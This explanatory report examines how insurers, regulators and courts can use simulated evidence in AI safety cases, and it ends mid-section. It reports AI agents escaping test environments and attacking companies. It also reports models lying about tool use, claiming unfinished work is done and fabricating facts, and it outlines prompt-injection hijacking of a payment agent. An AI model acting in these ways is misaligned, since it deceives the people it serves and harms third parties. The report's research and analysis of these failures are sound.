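# Simulated Evidence in Safety Cases for Advanced AI: When Insurers, Regulators and Courts Can Rely on It

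## Safety cases, insurance and simulated evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil installations write safety cases for their regulators, and developers of advanced AI have begun to adopt the practice. AI safety cases rely partly on simulated evidence, which comes from running the AI system, or a model of the losses it could cause, in an artificial setting instead of observing real use. Insurers have to decide how far to rely on this evidence before they take on the risk, and regulators have to decide before the system is released. A court may have to decide after an accident.

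### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The usual practice elsewhere was to show that a design followed fixed rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach, because an operator could obey the rules without assessing whether the plant as a whole was safe.

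In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and sketch each part for an imaginary AI model. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the sketch means a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is a set of claims that together imply the objective. The sketch uses an "inability argument", in which the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried because it falls short of every capability on a list of dangerous ones. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultation and reports from red teams, people who try to make the system misbehave. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. If the model's abilities grow past a stated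 margin, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one.

The developer bears the burden of proof, and the system is treated as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Its conclusion must also be about an outcome, whereas "We ran the best available tests" only describes a process. A million simulated runs without a failure are therefore not a safety case until someone explains why they imply that the objective holds in real use.

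Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since written partial templates, or "sketches". AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a modest use for these sketches, closer to finding weaknesses in a safety argument than to certifying that a system is safe. Researchers sketch the argument that a set of controls would suffice, look for future AI abilities that would invalidate it, and then build tests for those abilities.

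Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost much of what made the original method work. An aircraft engine counts as safe because its engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and firing birds into it is one late step among many. AI developers tend to argue, at release, that they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. This objection applies strongly to simulated evidence, most of which comes from a finished or nearly finished system. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who also want developers to build the case during development and keep it up to date afterwards. But they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, even if most practitioners believe they do.

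### How insurers price and bear a risk

Suppose a company pays its suppliers using an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions from a plain-language instruction. This example agent makes a million payments a year. One payment in 10,000 goes wrong in an ordinary way. For example, the agent pays an invoice twice and the company never recovers the $2,000. One in 100 million goes badly wrong, when a fraudster uses a message to take control of the agent and $50 million leaves the company's accounts.

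The expected loss is the average cost per year, found by multiplying each type of failure's frequency by its cost. Ordinary failures cost 100 × $2,000 = $200,000 a year. The bad failure happens once a century on average, so it adds 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000. The total is $700,000 a year, and more than two-thirds of it comes from an event the company could go decades without seeing.

An insurer takes over some of this in return for a price, the premium. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and here it is $10 million for any one loss. The insurer's expected payments are then $200,000 for ordinary failures and 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 for the bad one. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, offer a schematic formula for the premium:

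premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses together. If every adjustment is 1 and the profit margin is 10 per cent, the example agent's premium is $300,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $333,000. A real insurer would add its overheads.

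An exclusion is a clause that names losses the insurer will not pay for. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer covers part of an insurer's losses, often the largest, in return for part of the premium.

An insurer needs capital because premiums only cover its losses in an average year. The European Union's Solvency II rules, for example, require enough capital to absorb the next year's losses with a probability of 99.5 per cent, which means surviving a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer whose only policy was the one on the example agent would have to hold roughly $10 million against a premium of $333,000, because the bad failure happens more often than once in 200 years. If the insurer had a thousand such policies and the agents failed independently, it would expect ten bad failures a year and 19 in a 1-in-200 year. Premiums would cover the expected ten, so it would need capital for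 the other nine, which is $90 million, or $90,000 per policy. This reduction in capital per policy is most of what makes insurance affordable, and a flaw in one AI model that all thousand companies shared would undo it. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

### Which risks are insurable

Insurers have long judged new risks by criteria that Berliner set out in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. Simulation can help with some of these far more than with others.

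| Criterion | What it requires | What simulation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss happens by chance | Little |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate how often losses occur and how large they are | A great deal |
| Independence | One policyholder's loss does not make another's more likely | Some, once an analyst has assumed a shared cause |
| Bounded maximum loss | The worst case is one the insurer can survive | Some: attacks on the system suggest how bad a failure could be |
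| Economic feasibility | Both sides can accept the premium | Indirect help, since less uncertainty permits a lower price |
| No intentional act or moral hazard | The policyholder neither causes the loss on purpose nor grows careless after buying the policy | Almost nothing |

Generative AI does badly on the full list. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. In that assessment, the technology failed outright on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, and strained most of the other criteria. CSIS treats information asymmetry as the root problem, because an insurer cannot see which models a customer runs, what they are used for, or whether the controls the customer describes exist. The six-part version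 does not list information asymmetry separately. That omission matters for simulated evidence, which often comes from the party seeking coverage.

### Behaviour simulation and loss models

People use the word "simulation" for two different activities. A behaviour simulation runs the AI system on artificial or replayed tasks and counts its failures by type. A loss model calculates a distribution of financial losses from assumed events and their assumed frequencies and costs, and need not involve running the AI system. An insurer can use that distribution to find the loss in an average year or a 1-in-200 year. The calculation for the example agent above is a very small loss model.

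An insurable safety case needs both a behaviour simulation and a loss model. If a tester gives the example agent 100,000 artificial invoices, about ten payments will go wrong in the ordinary way. The run doesn't show whether a duplicate payment costs $2,000 or $20, because the cost depends on the suppliers and on how soon an accountant notices. The loss model includes the $2,000 cost, but its failure rate of one in 10,000 has to come from another source, and if an analyst guessed that rate, the premium is also a guess. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also measures safety as the probability of mass deaths, whereas an insurer needs losses in dollars, which no behaviour simulation produces without a further step.

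Trout and colleagues propose a way to combine the two. They would estimate how often an agent fails by testing it under expected conditions. Red teams would set an upper bound on severity by finding the most sensitive data the agent will leak or the largest transaction it will wrongly make. The price of each failure would come from records of AI incidents and of similar losses without AI. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text should cost about as much in court as an employee who does the same. The frequency estimates seem sound for common failures, but the upper bound is more doubtful because a criminal may have better methods or more time than the red team.

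### The market at the end of 2026

Insurers have taken on most of their AI risk without deciding to. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that never mention AI, such as cyber, professional liability and general liability policies. Leung and colleagues call this "silent-AI exposure", after the "silent cyber" problem that followed the NotPetya malware of 2017, when losses from a cyberattack fell on policies whose drafters had not considered one. Insurers have not priced the AI risk in these policies, and it is often unclear whether they would have to pay. For example, a hidden instruction in a document that hijacks an agent may or may not count as "unauthorized access" to a computer system.

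In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies, which made these questions more pressing. Several cyber insurers are now revising their policy wording, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

Other insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) from general liability policies whenever the harm arises out of generative AI. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for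 AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80 per cent of requests. An insurer that files for an exclusion does not have to use it, but Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of such exclusions already in force in August, with no admitted product (one that state regulators have cleared for sale) to replace the lost cover.

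John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest, since brokers earn their living by arranging cover, but his worry is reasonable. As AI spreads through ordinary work, it will become hard to say which losses arose out of it.

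A small specialist market sells explicit AI cover, with limits of up to about $50 million. Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL are among the sellers. The newest products pull in opposite directions:

- Cowbell will sell small American firms a separate policy from January 1, 2027. It responds to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without a required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A behaviour simulation could count events of just that kind.
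- Coalition argues against separate policies and has written AI explicitly into its existing ones, as Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported on December 2.

Leung and colleagues add a caution about all such products: public descriptions show what insurers advertise, and the contract decides what they pay.

Fifty million dollars would just about cover the example agent's bad failure. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate users will want 10 to 100 times as much, and the developers' own exposure is larger still. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for, and it warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can bear (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be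 too big*).

### Why claims data fall short

Car insurers set prices from long records of past claims, but insurers have hardly any such records for AI. Doyle spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", and public databases of AI incidents rarely give the cost in dollars.

The limited data available go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent may be handling tasks eight times as long by the time a one-year policy is renewed. The same researchers also compared an index of AI incidents with an index of use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew far faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. Severity seems to have risen, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If these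 trends are taken at face value, insurers who based prices on 2023 claims would have expected too many losses for a given amount of use and underestimated the size of each. The index's makers admit it is noisy, so the direction of the change matters more than the 80 per cent figure.

Simulation is appealing because it can produce something like a claims table, with types of failure and their frequencies, before any customer has made a claim. It also describes the specific system the insurer is pricing, whereas an industry average would combine agents that share a model but have very different safeguards. Trout and colleagues make this case well, though the lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs its own testing standard for AI agents and stands to gain if insurers agree.

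The case is much better for ordinary failures than for rare ones. The example agent makes about 100 ordinary errors a year, and a modest test would measure their rate before the first premium fell due. There is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years of real payments would contain no example of the $50 million failure, and a 99.9 per cent chance that a simulation of 100,000 payments would contain none.

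## Stating the claim the simulation must support

A simulation produces counts of what an AI system did, so it can only support a claim that such counts could contradict. "The system is safe" is too vague to test this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats such a sentence as a placeholder for more specific claims, such as that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". That claim specifies a use and a setting, but not what counts as a failure or how many failures are too many.

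### The parts of a testable claim

The example assumed the agent's failure rates, but a real insurer would not know them. Suppose the rates are unknown, the agent grows to 10 million tasks a year, and an ordinary failure (paying an invoice twice) now costs the company $5,000. Before release, the developer runs 1 million simulated tasks and counts 20 ordinary failures and no severe ones (the $50 million fraud).

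The developer could put its claim to an insurer in seven parts:

| Part | The example agent's claim | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named failure | The agent pays an invoice twice and the company does not recover the money | Two testers count different events |
| Rate per unit of use | At most 3 per 100,000 tasks | Any result fits the claim |
| Loss per failure | $5,000 on average | The rate has no price |
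| Volume of use | 10 million tasks a year | The rate has no annual total |
| System version | Version 4, with its safeguards on | An updated agent keeps the old agent's result |
| Setting | Invoices from approved suppliers, in one accounting package | Someone applies the result to payroll |
| Period | January to December 2027 | There is no date for checking the forecast |

Multiplying the rate, the volume and the cost gives ordinary losses of at most $1.5 million, a figure that both sides can check at the end of 2027.

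What a test result means can depend on the unit in which the system is used. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's published account of Claude 2. Testers gave the model 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of them, or 1.2 per cent. But they had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the account does not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so a claim about real use needs the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate without that number. The same problem arises with agents, because one task may involve hundreds of actions.

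The scope of a safety case includes the setting in which the system is used. Developers of self-driving cars similarly define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same idea for general AI models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Under this approach, the example agent's results on simulated invoices would not count towards a claim about payroll.

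The claim needs dates as well as a version number, because failure rates can change while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

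A developer can instead claim that version 4 is at least as safe as version 3. This claim is easier to support and may satisfy a regulator who accepted version 3, but it is of little use to an insurer who doesn't know what losses version 3 caused.

Published results rarely come close to stating the claim in full. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

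### What each decision-maker needs

An insurer needs a distribution of losses to set its premium and capital. Some policies simplify this by insuring the performance claim itself. Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when an AI system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. They set the target separately for each model and guarantee. Munich Re explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it estimates the chance of poor performance from historical data, which a newly released agent may not have.

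The number of tests is a poor substitute for such a claim. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced that insurers could cover its agents after the agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 categories of risk. An insurer would also want to know how many of those tests the agents failed. Even then, the share of tests failed would not be the failure rate per customer call, because the certification relies on adversarial simulations and most callers are not attackers.

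A regulator often doesn't need the risk expressed in dollars, but it does need a threshold, which someone should set before the results arrive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers compare their risk estimates with measurable tiers that they defined in advance, and they are supposed to release a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. They choose the acceptable level themselves, which weakens the test, but they cannot quietly change it afterwards. The tiers also depend on a model's capabilities, so a failure rate alone would not be enough to assign a model to a tier.

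The threshold has to come with a rule about uncertainty. If a regulator allowed the example agent 3 ordinary failures per 100,000 tasks, its simulated rate of 2 would pass, but the top of the 95 per cent range around that rate, 3.1, would exceed the limit.

A court usually has to decide whether a particular product caused a particular harm. Trout and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to honour the discount. A simulation in which the chatbot was right 999 times in 1,000 would not have helped the airline against the customer who got the wrong answer. Such a simulation might matter in a case about whether a company took reasonable care before release, but the version and setting simulated would have to match those in the accident.

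### The pricing formula, term by term

Most parts of the claim have a place in the premium formula that Trout and colleagues propose. With the adjustments written out, it is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Actuaries ordinarily use "severity" to mean the average loss per claim. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), an actuarial textbook, calculates it by dividing total losses by the number of claims. The example agent therefore needs a separate calculation for each type of failure, because a $5,000 loss and a $50 million loss cannot be usefully averaged until someone knows how often each occurs. Incident records can help estimate the size of losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents for this purpose, but does not treat any of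 them as direct evidence of how often AI agents cause claims.

Actuaries would normally estimate that frequency, the probability term, by dividing past claims by past exposure. Until records of claims and exposure exist, Trout and colleagues would rely on tests of the customer's own system, which they call performance evaluations.

Insurers usually approximate exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues would prefer a direct measure of use, such as the number of calls to the AI model. The unit of exposure has to match the unit used in the failure probability. If each task took dozens of calls, an insurer who multiplied a failure rate per task by the number of calls would overstate the loss many times over.

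The system specification covers features such as how much an agent may do without approval and how strong its safeguards are. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25 per cent for well-defended customers in cyber insurance, and differences of up to about 40 per cent in nuclear insurance. If the evaluation ran with a safeguard on, the measured failure rate already reflects it, and a discount for that safeguard would count it twice. Discounts should therefore only reward features that the test left out.

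The sector term makes an agent more expensive to insure if it works in financial services than if it manages a shop's stock. Trout and colleagues consider the accumulation loading the most uncertain term, and insurers cannot estimate it by testing one customer's agent.

The formula from Trout and colleagues provides for profit but not for expenses. Werner and Modlin include both. In their example, each unit of exposure has $300 of expected losses and $25 of fixed expenses, while variable expenses such as commission take 25 per cent of the premium and profit takes 10 per cent. The premium is $325 ÷ 0.65 = $500. With every adjustment set to 1, the formula from Trout and colleagues would give $300 ÷ 0.9 = $333, so an insurer who used it as it stands would charge too little. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how companies adopt AI, also includes charges for expenses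 and for losses under stress.

### Whether failed attacks put a ceiling on severity

Trout and colleagues rely on performance evaluations for frequency and on red teaming for severity. They write that red teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution", which is wrong as stated.

If a red team spends two weeks attacking the example agent and the largest false payment it obtains is $40,000, the team has proved that a loss of that size is possible but has not ruled out a $50 million loss. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) explains that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do, because nobody can search every possible input. Results also depend on who is in the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use, according to the *International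 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A failed attack is still some evidence, and Kaur shows how to weigh it. If an attack campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the same campaign would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable systems, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Developers could measure the success rate against unsafe systems by attacking a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that almost none report it. A campaign counts as one trial, even if the attackers try a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

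Trout and colleagues write elsewhere that red teaming measures failure "under a given level of adversarial pressure". The claim is defensible with that condition, but it must then include the attacker's time, skill and access as part of the setting.

Limits that the agent cannot override set a firmer ceiling. If the company's bank requires a phone call before more than $100,000 can leave the account in a day, a hijacked agent cannot send $50 million overnight, however clever the attacker's message. Trout and colleagues describe a related safeguard, the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. The example agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' invoices, sees the company's accounts and sends money.

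### The example agent's ordinary losses

Twenty failures in 1 million simulated tasks is a rate of 2 per 100,000. At that rate, 10 million tasks a year would produce 200 failures. If each failure costs $5,000, the expected ordinary loss is $1 million a year.

Twenty is a small count, so a second run of the same simulation might well produce 15 or 26. Analysts usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent range, using a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 repetitions. Health officials use such ranges for rare deaths, and a table in the State of Indiana's *Indiana Infant Mortality Report* lists the multipliers for 20 events as 0.611 and 1.544. Multiplying $1 million by these figures gives a range of about $0.6 million to $1.5 million.

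This assumes that the simulated tasks are independent, which they may not be if, for example, the developer wrote 100,000 invoices and made ten variants of each. Kaur gives the standard correction, dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the million tasks count as about 526,000 independent ones. The range then widens to roughly $0.5 million to $1.8 million.

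More runs would narrow the range. If the developer ran 10 million independent tasks and counted 200 failures, it would be about $0.87 million to $1.15 million. But these ranges are based only on the failure rate in the simulation, and the insurer pays for failures in real use. The two rates differ when fidelity is poor, meaning that the simulated setting, or the system's behaviour in it, does not match real use. For instance, real invoices may be messier than simulated ones, or the real accounting software may time out and lead the agent to pay the same invoice twice.

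A simulated rate could realistically be several times too high or too low. Williams and colleagues forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour by replaying past conversations with a new model. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, though one was 21 times too low. If the example agent's simulated rate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, its expected ordinary loss could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $5 million, even before sampling error. Ten times as many runs would not narrow that range, because every run would share the same flaw.

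Real use would narrow it quickly. In its first month the agent would carry out about 830,000 tasks. The company should see about 17 ordinary failures if the simulated rate was right, 3 if it was five times too high, and 83 if it was five times too low. Real use would provide no such early check on the $50 million failure, whose rate the simulation leaves almost unknown.

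## Forecasting common failures by simulating a deployment

A developer can narrow the gap between simulated and real failure rates by testing on real tasks instead of invented ones. Deployment simulation replays samples of past use with a new AI system to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with how often it misbehaved after release.

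### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the one the user actually received.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
4. The developer writes grading instructions for each kind of failure and freezes them. Another AI model applies them to the simulated replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
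5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The company using the example agent could do this with its own records. Before replacing version 4 with version 5, it would take a sample of past invoices, cut off the record of each task just before version 4 decided whether to pay, and let version 5 decide instead.

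Freezing the instructions prevents the developer from redefining a failure after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. If the grader overlooks half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate, which is what determines an insurer's payouts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), one grader for coding agents had a 97.6 per cent detection rate on 21 transcripts that staff had labelled severe, but only 69 per cent on 63 borderline ones.

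The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model or how one mistake leads to another. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Longer simulations may still help with some agents. For example, an agent that records a supplier's bank details incorrectly could send payments to the wrong account all week.

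### The ChatGPT study

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models from August 2025 to March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine involve the model's conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team made the forecasts for earlier models after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered one set of forecasts before release, improved the simulation after release, and registered a second set the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, which is a fair test of whether the method can predict unseen outcomes but doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

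The sample also left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files, and the interface other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. An AI agent that a company wants to insure probably falls into one of those categories, so the company could not simply adopt the ChatGPT rates.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Models fail far more often on these tests than in ordinary use, but a developer can still check whether the failure rate rises or falls from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues compared the tests with the simulation on the forbidden-content failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the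 older tests did so in 7 (54 per cent).

The gap comes to five cases. Three of them concern extremist content, where the older tests found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict the direction of change. Among the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times, both little better than chance. The simulation is useful for detecting large changes.

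The forecasts also followed the actual rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of failure and model. But a high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others under every model, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have one. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

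A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows the range of accuracy. The rates are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
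| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is its forecast of lying about tools. The rate of such lying tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5 per cent. An insurer who relied on GPT-5.2's record would have missed the increase.

### Where the forecasts failed

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would be about one-sixth as common as under GPT-5.2, but it was three times as common. This is the forecast that was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

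Fifteen of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more serious kind of error in a safety case.

The team had registered a demanding test in advance: would the simulation beat the assumption that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2? They scored each forecast rate *f* against the *K* failures found in *N* real replies:

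score = −[K × ln f + (N − K) × ln(1 − f)] ÷ N

A lower score is better, because it means the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three.

That average depends heavily on a few common failures. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while excluding lying about tools would have put it far behind. An earlier version of the analysis had the simulation ahead, but it used a miscopied rate for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7.

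The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than the older tests is also weak. Its estimates were closer to the observed rates in six of the nine categories that allow a comparison, and chance would produce such an advantage about 5 per cent of the time. But the team does not treat this result as confirmation, because it had corrected an error in the older tests' figures after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts the team registered before release, that probability was 13 per cent.

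Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did well in the categories that mattered, those where the failure rate changed. It predicted the new rate better than the previous model's actual rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that stayed about the same. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but nobody knows before release which failures will change. A cautious insurer could use the simulated rate or the previous model's actual rate, whichever is higher. For GPT-5.4, that rule would have cut the worst underestimate from a factor of 21 to about 3.5, but it would also have produced some overestimates, the largest by a factor of nearly 5. The rule was chosen in hindsight from one release, so it needs testing on others.

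There is less evidence on how well simulation finds new kinds of failure. The team knows of only one significant new misbehaviour in these ChatGPT releases, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team ran the automated audit on a simulation of that release only afterwards, but the audit would have found the behaviour beforehand. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the company cannot expect to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a limit that excludes the example agent's $50 million fraud but not its duplicate payments.

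### Separating the setting from the users

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because users start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations.

The researchers first had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference from the actual failure rate had to come from the setting. They then compared this run with the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 had replayed conversations from GPT-5.2. Both runs used the same model and setting, so the difference between them came from the conversations.

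The setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed this. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, and replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce their effect further.

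This is encouraging, since a developer can repair its own software but cannot control its users. However, the four models came out within seven months of one another, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If version 5 of the example agent could also negotiate payment terms with suppliers, none of version 4's past tasks would include a negotiation.

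An insurer can ask for part of this check before release. The company would replay version 4's past tasks with version 4 and compare the simulated failure rate with the one in its accounts. If the simulation cannot reproduce a rate the company already knows, its forecast for version 5 deserves little weight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a check of this kind. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct, although several of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance.

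### Comparing one simulation with another

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also changed its forecasting method. It runs the old and new models through the same simulation and reports the difference, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. This comparison suits a claim that a new version is at least as safe as the last one.

An insurer needs the rate itself, and can estimate it by applying the simulated percentage change to the old model's real rate. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3 per cent. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the unadjusted forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the adjustment would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92.1 to 81.4 when the actual rate was 110.2.

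For the example agent, suppose that version 4 makes 3 duplicate payments per 100,000 real tasks. In a simulation where both versions run on the same replayed tasks, version 4 makes 2 per 100,000 and version 5 makes 1. The simulated rate has halved, so the adjusted forecast for version 5 is half of version 4's real rate, or 1.5 per 100,000. At 10 million tasks a year and $5,000 a failure, the expected loss is $750,000 a year, compared with $500,000 if the insurer used the simulated rate without adjusting it.

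A regulator may care more about a developer's track record, and OpenAI's is incomplete. The company published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026, and described them as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. Developers should improve their simulations, but one that wants credit for its forecasts also needs to keep a working copy of the measurements it used to make them.

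The GPT-5.5 forecasts also showed a rise in fabricated facts, which OpenAI thought might be a false alarm caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi objected that a developer that hasn't had time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst until it does. Insurers should adopt the same rule, because developers have less reason to look for errors that make a model seem safer than it is.

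### Simulating tools, files and services

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, databases and outside services. A developer can rarely reconstruct all of these as they were during the original task. It also can't safely run an unreleased model on the live versions, because the model might cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

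Williams and colleagues used another AI model to play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They gave it four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same answer as before;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of past commands and responses;
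- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

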